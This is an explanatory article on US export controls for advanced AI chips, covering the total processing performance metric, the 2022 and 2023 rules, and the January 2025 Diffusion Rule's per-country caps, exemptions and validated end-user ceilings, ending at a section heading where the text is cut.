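# Country caps on imports of advanced AI chips, and the objections of US allies

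## AI chips, export licenses and how computing power is counted

A country cap on AI chips limits the total computing power of advanced chips that a government will license for export to one country over a set period. The United States set such caps in the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and removed in November 2026. Closer allies faced no cap, and the partners that did face one objected. The US government has since tried other ways of deciding who may buy how much. All of these attempts rely on a unit for measuring a chip's computing power and on an older system of export licenses, which the government extended to AI chips in October 2022 out of concern about China.

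### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip that does one kind of arithmetic very fast. A neural network, the type of program behind chatbots and image generators, consists mostly of large tables of numbers. Running it means multiplying those tables together, which is done by multiplying two numbers, adding the result to a running total, and repeating this billions of times. An accelerator can do many thousands of these steps at once, while an ordinary processor does only a handful. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors (GPUs), and the Californian company Nvidia sells more of them than anyone else. Its H100, launched in 2022, became the standard chip for AI work over the next two years.

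A single H100 is of little strategic interest because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together over fast links. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's numbers using an enormous body of text. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,000 H100s. A single H100 running at its theoretical peak would have taken about 1,200 years. Answering one user's question takes far less computation, but a service with millions of users also needs many chips.

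Export controls on AI chips are largely about quantity. In 2023 US officials invited proposals for chips that would work only in small groups, and offered to consider exempting them from the controls. Their example was a set of up to 256 accelerators with a very slow connection to anything outside the set, which could handle small and medium training jobs but not the largest ones.

### How an export license works

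The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president power over exports of sensitive technology. The act directs the president to use that power mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work and keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item and its destination. Since October 2022, the list has had an entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, and another for computers that contain them, 4A090.

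BIS publishes in advance how it will treat license applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. It decides some applications case by case, with no default. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that most of what the press calls a chip ban is a license requirement combined with a presumption of denial. An administration that wants to sell to a "banned" country can therefore start approving applications and leave the license requirement in place.

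A license exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a license. In 2022, BIS allowed very few exceptions for advanced chips. They covered repairs and software updates for equipment already lawfully exported, and shipments made by or for the US government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into country groups, which are listed in a table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Groups A:5 and A:6 hold countries that the United States trusts with sensitive goods. Group D covers countries of concern, with columns that include D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A country can appear in several columns, and even in both A and D, as Israel does.

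### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a law that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss most of the trade. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies US export law to some foreign-made goods because they are made with American tools.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. A foreign-made chip comes under US law if it passes a product test and a destination test. It passes the product test if it is powerful enough for entry 3A090 and is either the direct product of specified US technology or software, or made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and production machines, so the test covers practically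 every leading AI chip. Under the 2022 rule, a chip passed the destination test if the seller had "knowledge" that it was going to China, or into a computer going there.

The rule also applies to companies that have no American owner. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. According to CSIS, the US restrictions on selling this memory to China, introduced in December 2024, covered the two Korean firms because they make all their chips with US equipment.

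A contract manufacturer may not know how powerful a customer's design is, so in 2023 BIS gave factories a rough test. If a chip, or a product built around it, has more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) and high-bandwidth memory, and the order comes from a country or company of concern, the factory should assume it needs a license until it learns otherwise.

One commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that applying it so broadly, especially to less sensitive goods, would push foreign companies to design their products without American parts and tools. BIS declined to narrow the rule but promised to watch for this effect.

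### Total processing performance

A control on powerful chips needs a definition of powerful. The one in use since late 2023 comes from the second of the two main chip rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued after exporters complained that the original metric was ambiguous. Its unit is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

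For the H100 in its most powerful version, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its tables. The TPP formula excludes the shortcut, which halves the figure to about 989 trillion operations, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps:

2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same score for both. The formula includes bit length because a manufacturer could otherwise raise or lower a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter or longer numbers.

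The main control threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's H100 has more than three times the threshold TPP. The company's previous flagship, the A100 from 2020, is just above the threshold at 4,992.

Buyers could get around a threshold for single chips by buying more chips of a smaller kind. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. A chip of 1,600 TPP or more also falls under the strictest control if its performance density is at least 5.92. If a manufacturer split the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have about 3,950 TPP, below the 4,800 threshold. The control would still apply because each chip would have a density of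 about 19, the same as the whole H100.

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance. It leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a real data center performs. It is useful to regulators because anyone can calculate it from a data sheet and add it up across chips. Ten thousand H100s, for example, total 158 million TPP. An amount of computing power given in "H100-equivalents" is a TPP total divided by 15,800, the TPP of one H100. A cap on a whole country's imports needs a common unit of this kind.

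### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The US controls on China began in late August 2022, when the government notified Nvidia and its rival AMD by letter that they would need licenses to ship certain chips there, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. On October 7, BIS issued a general rule that required a license to export advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell harmless buyers from dangerous ones.

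The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it both reached the same 4,800 level for arithmetic speed and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its two leading chips with slower links, and legally sold them to Chinese customers. A year later BIS, without naming products, concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. The October 2023 rule replaced the link-speed test with tests of TPP and performance density.

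It also created a license exception for less powerful data-center chips and for chips above 4,800 TPP that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as the best gaming cards. An exporter could send these to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, provided BIS did not object.

For the history of country caps, the more important change in 2023 was geographical. BIS extended the license requirement from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that were also in A:5 or A:6. For a chip like the H100, the position from November 2023 to the end of 2024 was this:

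| Destination | License requirement |
|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | License required; presumption of denial |
| Other countries in D:1 or D:4, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam | License required; presumption of approval, but of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| All other countries, among them Poland, Brazil and Singapore | No license, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |

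The license requirement covered the Gulf states because they were in D:4, the country group for missile technology concerns. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates stayed in D:4 until July 2026, when BIS moved it to the trusted group A:5. BIS extended the requirement to such countries because it feared that their chips would be sent on to China, but it chose them from lists that it kept for other purposes. As a result, a data center in Riyadh needed a US license for its first H100, while one in Singapore could order thousands without one. BIS expected the wider requirement to produce only about 200 extra applications a year.

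### Diversion and remote access

Diversion means passing chips from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. BIS already had reports in 2023 that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and it responded by basing license requirements on a buyer's headquarters as well as its location. For instance, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license that a Malaysian firm there did not.

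This worked only as far as sellers could tell who was buying. Outside the D groups, an exporter needed a license only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were for a company from an arms-embargoed country. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and for a related control it told exporters to weigh the information they received in the normal course of business. But a seller might have very little such information about a reseller with no visible Chinese owner. There was also no limit on how many chips one country could import, so a sudden jump in orders from a small market could look suspicious without breaking any limit.

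A company in Beijing can use H100s without smuggling them by renting them in a foreign data center, sending its data over the internet and getting a trained model back. US export rules apply to shipments and transfers of goods, software and technology, and in a 2009 advisory opinion BIS treated the sale of computing capacity as a service outside those rules. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that Chinese users could shift their work to computers in other countries, possibly even in the United States.

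BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. Its 2023 rule covered Chinese cloud companies that built their own data centers abroad, because the headquarters test applied to the purchase of the chips. For locally or American-owned data centers that rented to Chinese customers, BIS only asked for comments, including on whether cloud companies should have to check who their customers were. It did not adopt a license requirement aimed at such rentals until November 2026, in a rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. At the end of 2024, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could still buy any number of H100s for its own data center without a US license.

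## The January 2025 rule that capped each country's computing power

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule, which would have ended unlimited purchases of this kind. The rule required a license for chips like the H100 in every country, with terms that depended on the buyer's country. Eighteen exempt allies could go on buying without a cap. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau remained under a presumption of denial. The remaining countries, roughly 150, each received a country cap, which the rule calls a "country allocation".

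### The text of the cap

The cap was in one paragraph of the export regulations, 15 CFR 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(B). That paragraph was still in the government's online edition of the regulations in June 2026 (eCFR, *§ 742.6 Regional stability*), although BIS had long since told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

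The rule gave each capped country 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for the years 2025 to 2027. Below that figure, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would review license applications under a presumption of approval. It could still turn down a buyer it suspected of diversion, so a country was not guaranteed its full allocation. Once a country reached the figure, a "policy of denial" applied, which is stricter than a presumption of denial. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide to the rule, takes it to mean that BIS would simply refuse.

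The figure was a default that could rise by up to 100% for a country whose government gave Washington security assurances. Companies with validated end user status had separate limits. BIS set no figure for the years after 2027 and planned to review later allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

### What counted toward the cap

BIS defined the 790 million TPP as a "cumulative installed base", meaning the total computing power installed in a country, rather than a yearly import limit. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a country that used up its cap in 2025 or 2026 could therefore import no more under it until after 2027.

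The rule is less clear about chips that leave service. BIS wrote in the preamble, the explanatory text before the legal amendments, that chips would stop counting after loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. The regulation itself contains no such deduction and has BIS add up the TPP of all chips licensed to a destination since the start of 2025. The preamble also gives a different formula, which adds up the licenses of "a given calendar year" and would suit a yearly quota better than a three-year stock.

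BIS never had to decide whether scrapped chips still counted toward a country's cap, but the answer would have mattered once countries began replacing old chips. Suppose a country imported 30,000 H100s in 2025, about 475 million TPP, and its operators scrapped 10,000 of them in 2027. The country would then have room for another 473 million TPP if scrapped chips stopped counting, but only 315 million if they still counted.

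Chips that reached a country before 2025 did not count toward its cap. Countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, which had been able to buy chips without a license, therefore kept what they had and received a full cap on top. The exact date when counting began is uncertain. The rule's preamble gives the effective date, January 13, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's web page for exporters, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gives January 1. Sellers did not have to comply until May 15, so they could ship to Singapore without a license until then, and a total of licensed chips would have missed those shipments.

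Small orders did not count against the cap either. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license if the chips came directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders in this category. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. Even so, ten unrelated buyers could together receive 807 million TPP over three years, more than their country's whole cap.

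Perkins Coie lists one more exclusion, for chips sent to private companies that develop, make or store such hardware before it goes to its final user. Without that exclusion, a country could have used up its cap on servers that its factories assembled for export.

To count each license accurately against a country's cap, BIS required every application to include a purchase order or similarly firm contract for the actual quantity, although the contract could depend on BIS granting the license. Exporters had to file a separate application for each capped country and state the total TPP. Licenses would generally last one year. These conditions made it harder for a seller to reserve part of a country's cap with speculative orders and leave it unused.

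BIS promised to publish the running totals so that a buyer in Brazil, for example, could see how much of the country's allocation was left before signing a contract. Its web page for exporters has a "Country Allocation Dashboard" that lists each country's allocation and the TPP licensed to date. The last update is dated January 15, 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

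The rule's paragraph on capped countries also applied to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they wanted to install the chips. For example, an Indian company that wanted to build a large data center in Frankfurt would have needed a license. Germany was an exempt ally, but the license exception for exempt allies was open only to companies whose ultimate parent was also based in one. As worded, the capped-country paragraph covered the Indian company's license application.

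A neighboring paragraph of the regulation, however, sets a presumption of approval, with no cap, for shipments to exempt allies, and it is unclear from the regulation which paragraph prevails. Perkins Coie applies the cap only to exports that the more generous paragraph does not cover, which would favor the Indian company. It is also unclear which country's total would have risen, because BIS planned to count chips by destination and Germany had no cap.

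### From TPP to chips

The cap of 790 million TPP equals exactly 50,000 H100s at the chip's rounded TPP of 15,800, and the White House announced it as 50,000 advanced GPUs. With Nvidia's unrounded specification, about 15,830 TPP, the cap comes to about 49,900 chips. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. A later Bureau of Industry and Security rule is roughly consistent with the H100 figure, since it lists the H200, which pairs the same processor with more memory, among chips below 21,000 TPP.

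The cap was fixed in TPP, but the TPP of new chips kept rising. Nvidia's B200, its main new data-center chip for early 2025, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 36,000 TPP. The GB300, from later in 2025, performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 60,000 TPP. For Rubin, the 2026 generation, Nvidia advertises 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training, or 140,000 TPP.

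| Nvidia chip | Generation | TPP per chip | Chips under one cap | Power for the chips and their servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 15,830 | 49,900 | 64 megawatts |
| B200 | Early 2025 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 39 megawatts |
| GB300 | Late 2025 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 25 megawatts |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 5,600 | 17 megawatts |

The chip counts for the B200 and GB300 agree with those of CSIS, which took its conversion from the research firm SemiAnalysis. CSIS also estimated that the cap would allow about 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation, assuming that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. The cap would allow fewer Rubin chips than that, even though Rubin comes a year earlier. Nvidia advertises a higher speed for Rubin when it runs finished models, 50,000 trillion operations per second, and at that speed the cap would allow only 3,950 chips.

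Each GB300 does more than an H100, so 13,200 GB300s have the same total TPP as 49,900 H100s. But the GB300 reaches its TPP of 60,000 only at 4 bits. At 16 bits, a common length for training, it performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second, which would give it a TPP of 40,000. A country that filled its cap with GB300s would therefore have about a third less 16-bit computing power than one that filled it with H100s. Its chips' combined memory speed, which often limits how fast a model can answer users, would also be more than a third lower. The cap was therefore somewhat tighter with the newer chip for buyers who did not work at 4 bits, although the legal figure had not changed.

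Newer chips still need less electricity for the same TPP, and a training run spread over 13,200 of them needs fewer connections than one spread over 49,900 older chips.

### How the cap compares with a large data center

The power figures in the table are estimates. An eight-chip H100 server from Nvidia draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and fans. For 49,900 chips, this comes to 64 megawatts before cooling. The GB300 estimate assumes about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, and the Rubin estimate assumes about 3.

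The cap allowed enough chips for an installation that was large but not extraordinary by the standards of early 2025. CSIS compares it with the roughly 25,000 A100s used to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Measured in TPP, the cap was more than six times as large. Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, is harder to compare because sources disagree about its size. CSIS describes 100,000 H100s as three times the capacity of Colossus, which would make the cap larger than the site. But xAI announced 100,000 H100s there in 2024 and about 200,000 chips by early 2025. By xAI's figures, a capped country could import about a quarter as many chips over three years as the company had at that one site when the period began. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 200,000 chips draw around 255 megawatts.

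By September 2026, the largest operating AI data center was xAI's Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts for its computers, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is about 15 times the power that one country's full cap of H100s would use. A site with that much power could hold as many GB300s as the caps of 38 countries combined would allow.

A full cap was nevertheless enough to train a powerful model. The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the trained numbers, or weights, of unpublished models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was BIS's marker for the most advanced systems. If a country put all 49,900 H100s in one data center and ran them at 40% of their theoretical peak, a realistic rate for a large training run, 10²⁶ operations would take about 59 days:

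10²⁶ ÷ (49,900 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds

BIS expected capped countries to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". A country that pooled its whole cap would have stayed short of the frontier only if the leading companies had moved well past 10²⁶ operations in the meantime. In practice, several companies, universities and public bodies would have shared the chips, and few of them would have had enough for a training run on that scale.

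The cap looks smallest when compared with the plans of countries that were building data centers for foreign customers. Malaysia, for example, had about 100 megawatts of data-center capacity in 2023. Using SemiAnalysis data, CSIS expected it to have about 3,500 megawatts by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the newest Nvidia chips. If Malaysia had imported H100s up to the cap, they would have used less than 4% of that half; GB300s would have used less than 2%. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, almost ten times what the capped number of H100s would draw. To fill the rest of the new buildings, operators would have had to rely on chips from before 2025, small orders or companies with validated end user status.

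### One figure for India and Malta

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, includes the list of exempt allies. India, with about 1.45 billion people, and Malta, with about 570,000, are not on it, so both had the same cap of 790 million TPP. That allowed the equivalent of one H100 chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 or 12 in Malta.

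The cap hardly restricted Malta, which would have run short of money and electricity long before reaching it. Buying enough H100s to reach the cap would have cost about 5% of the country's annual economic output, and running them would have used nearly a fifth of its average electricity consumption. In India, a single large data center could have exhausted the national cap. The same chips would have cost about 0.03% of India's annual output and used about 0.03% of its electricity.

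BIS called these allocations "uniform default country allocations" and did not adjust them for population, wealth or existing computing power. CSIS notes that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same category as Yemen. A uniform figure makes some sense if the concern is the training of dangerous models, because 50,000 chips can train the same model in Malta as in India. It fits poorly with the White House's other stated purpose for the cap, which was to supply foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Such demand grows with population, so a chatbot for India's schools needs many more chips than one for Malta's.

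Each capped country had the same limit of 790 million TPP, so the roughly 150 caps added up to nearly 120 billion TPP, or 7.5 million H100s. India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, had about one 150th of this. Most small countries would have left nearly all of their share unused, and the regulation gave them no way to transfer it to another country. But if India's cap was full, an Indian data-center company could have applied to build in Sri Lanka or Nepal instead.

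## Who was exempt from the cap, and how others could get more

The Diffusion Rule left 18 destinations without a cap. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The official list also names the United States, so American companies had the same standing as companies from these allies. Buyers elsewhere could get chips outside the cap, or ask their government to have it raised.

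### How the government chose the exempt allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two criteria for exempting an ally. The ally's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. The White House used similar terms in its announcement. Later in the rule's preamble, however, BIS justified the same list of exempt allies with a different second criterion, that the ecosystem encourage uses with "significant economic benefits".

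BIS published no assessment of any country against these criteria, so a government left off the list could not tell which one it had failed. The rule also has no procedure for joining the list. Outsiders can check the first criterion against a country's export laws and enforcement record, but the second is loose enough to fit almost any US partner with a technology industry.

The list also differs from BIS's older lists of trusted countries, A:5 and A:6. Poland, Portugal and India were in A:5, the more trusted group, yet each had a cap, while Taiwan was in A:6 and was exempt. NATO membership does not explain the choice either, since 19 of the alliance's 32 members had caps and neutral Ireland did not.

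Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the exempt allies as a mix of US partners in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, countries with key roles in the AI supply chain (Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan), and close NATO allies. This description fits most of the exempt countries, but BIS did not list a supply chain role among its criteria.

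### What the exemption gave them

Companies in these countries could buy any number of chips under a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, provided their ultimate parent was also from a listed country. Before the first shipment, the seller had to obtain a certification from the company that would own the chips, although the White House announced that "no restrictions" applied to these sales.

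In that certification, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users, or to any company located or headquartered outside the listed countries, without permission from BIS. It also promised not to rent them to such a company for training a model covered by the rule's new control on model weights, which started at 10²⁶ training operations. A French cloud company could therefore have rented computing power to a Polish start-up for most purposes, but it would have needed permission from BIS to let the start-up train a model that large.

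Each buyer had to sign the certification only once. The seller had to send it to BIS if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s. Another sentence in the regulation requires sellers to submit the certification and mentions no threshold, but the paragraph on reporting limits the duty to these large buyers. With the threshold, BIS would have learned who was building large clusters in allied countries without receiving a file on every purchase.

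### Small orders and other license exceptions

The exception for small orders covered up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year and applied everywhere except in arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The buyer had to certify that it had not already reached the limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s). A buyer that reached its annual limit had to report this itself.

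A seller could not see what its customer had bought from other sellers, so it had to rely on the customer's word. BIS could compare the certifications only after the chips had shipped. The exception did not cover transfers within a country, so a university that had bought 1,000 H100s could not use it to sell half of them to a neighboring institution.

If a company from an exempt ally owned chips that another company operated, the owner could count them against the operator's annual limit instead of its own. As worded, this would have let a Dutch investor buy 1,700 H100s a year for each of five independent operators in Brazil.

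BIS wrote the separate exception for companies that develop, make or store AI hardware so that the worldwide license requirement would not interrupt supply chains. Companies using the exception could not train models on the chips. They also had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility, and update them at least every six months. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept this exception when it removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

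An older exception, for the best gaming cards and other powerful chips not meant for data centers, became available in nearly every country.

### Universal validated end users

A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance, so its suppliers do not need a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this system to data centers in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule divided it into a universal status for companies from the listed countries and a national status for companies from anywhere except arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, both needed approval.

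With universal status, a company could build data centers in any country that was neither arms-embargoed nor Macau. It had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, the section of the export regulations on applications, sets three limits on where the company could put its computing power:

- No more than 25% could be outside the United States and the exempt allies.
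- No more than 7% could be in any one capped country.
- If the company had its headquarters in the United States, no more than 50% could be outside the United States.

The percentages applied to the total TPP of all advanced AI chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Take a US cloud company with a million H100-equivalents. It had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could place up to 250,000 in capped countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them:

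1,000,000 × 7% = 70,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 billion TPP

Malaysia's cap was 50,000 H100s. The American company could have installed the equivalent of 70,000 there, 40% more than all the Malaysian buyers under the cap combined. Its chips would not have reduced what those buyers could import, because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not count shipments to validated end users against the host country's cap. Two more cloud companies of the same size could have done the same, bringing the total to the equivalent of 210,000 H100s.

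The 7% limit rose with a company's total computing power, while the country cap was fixed. A company needed a total of about 714,000 H100-equivalents for its 7% share to match one country's cap. A company with 200,000, roughly what xAI had in Memphis in early 2025, could have placed only 14,000 in each capped country.

Universal status could have been a disadvantage for a small company. A company with 20,000 H100s could have had no more than 1,400 in a single capped country, fewer than the 1,700 it could have bought there every year as small orders. It would have done better to apply for national status.

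### National validated end users

BIS had already negotiated a similar arrangement with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. In exchange for access to Nvidia chips, G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the negotiations took months and frustrated most of those involved. National status was meant to replace such negotiations with published conditions and a single approval.

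Approval covered one country, and a company needed a separate one for each additional country. In each, it had a ceiling of its own, which rose over time:

| Period | Ceiling per company and country, in TPP | H100-equivalents, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
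| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These figures are totals for installed computing power, so a company with 60,000 H100s in June 2025 could add only 20,000 in July before reaching the ceiling of 80,000. The regulation itself states that lost, broken or resold chips no longer count toward these ceilings, but it does not state this for the country cap.

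BIS based the ceilings for validated companies on the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, and set them about 12 months behind that need. By 2027, one validated company could own more than six times as much computing power as its country's cap allowed, and several could operate in the same country. The cap was a firm limit only for buyers that BIS had not vetted. BIS said it wanted the cap to push companies to apply for validated status.

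The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the accounting with a hypothetical company, ABC. Chips that ABC bought under ordinary licenses counted against its host country's cap. Once ABC became a national validated end user, it had its own ceiling, and its new chips did not count against the country's cap. BIS did not make clear whether it would also subtract the chips ABC had already received from the country's total. If it did, each approval could have freed part of the cap for other buyers.

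### What a validated company had to do

Most of the conditions in Part 748 applied to both kinds of status. The company could not have ties, including joint research, to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. It also could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in arms-embargoed countries, which in practice would have ruled out Huawei's. BIS could inspect the company's sites, and the company had to report its chips at each facility twice a year.

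Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Former employees of the Chinese government or armed forces could not have unescorted access. Companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet the main rules on data-center security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

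Validated companies also needed permission to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations outside the listed countries, though they could run finished models there. A company at its 2027 ceiling of 320,000 H100s could have performed that many operations in about nine days at 40% of theoretical peak, but it would still have needed permission for the training run. BIS exempted models no more capable than the best published one, so the restriction would have loosened as published models improved.

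Companies with national status also had to give BIS lists of their current customers, and applicants had to name potential customers as well unless the law prevented it. The companies had to show they could verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by measuring how quickly the chips answered signals from nearby secure servers. The response time puts an upper limit on the distance between the chips and the servers.

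BIS promised companies with universal status that it would attach no conditions to their original approval beyond the published ones. It made no such promise to national applicants, which could face further requirements depending on their location. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy had to approve each company unanimously, but it could remove a company by majority vote.

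The regulation is inconsistent about whether a national applicant also needed its government's cooperation. Under one passage, the US government "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status. Under another, eligibility requires an arrangement between the two governments, and BIS may revoke the status if either side ends it. On the second reading, a company with excellent security could still be ineligible because its government had no agreement with the United States.

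### Doubling a country's cap

A government could also negotiate for all its buyers at once. If it gave security assurances, BIS could raise the country's cap to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, or 100,000 H100s. The White House described a broader deal, in which the country would align its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with those of the United States, but the text of the regulation does not mention clean energy.

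The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the talks, and BIS would add successful countries to a public list, which was empty when BIS published the rule. A company could prompt negotiations by asking for a higher cap in its license application and naming officials in its government for Washington to contact. BIS set no deadline for an answer and did not explain when a country would get less than the full increase.

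### A local company that wants 60,000 chips

Suppose a Brazilian-owned data-center company wanted 60,000 H100s, about 948 million TPP, by the end of 2027. Through small orders, it could have obtained 1,700 a year, or 5,100 over the three years, and would have needed 35 years to reach 60,000.

With ordinary licenses, it could have received at most 50,000, and only if no other buyer in Brazil had used any of the cap. Its small orders would have brought the total to 55,100. BIS would have refused a license for the remaining 4,900.

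If Brazil's government had secured a doubled cap, the company could have bought all 60,000 chips under license, provided other buyers took no more than 40,000. It would not have needed the full security program of a validated end user, although BIS could still have attached conditions to its licenses. The company's main difficulty would have been timing, because it could not control the talks between the two governments or stop a competitor from filing first.

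National validated status would have given a Brazilian company a ceiling of about 60,000 H100s from April 2025 and 80,000 from July, regardless of what other Brazilian companies bought. The company would have had to replace any prohibited Chinese equipment, bring its buildings and staff vetting up to the American standard and disclose its customers. It might also have needed the Brazilian government to reach an arrangement with Washington.

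The company could not have applied for universal status because it was not from a listed country. If a Dutch group had bought it, the group could have applied, but would have needed about 857,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to place 60,000 of them in Brazil. The company could also have stayed independent and rented computing power from an American cloud provider with universal status. It would not have had to apply, but the provider would have owned the chips.

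The choice of chip would also have mattered. Sixty thousand of Nvidia's newer GB300s total 3.6 billion TPP, more than twice the doubled cap. To own that many in Brazil, the company would have needed national status and would have had to wait until October 2026 for its ceiling to rise high enough.

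## The argument for a cap instead of a ban or free sale

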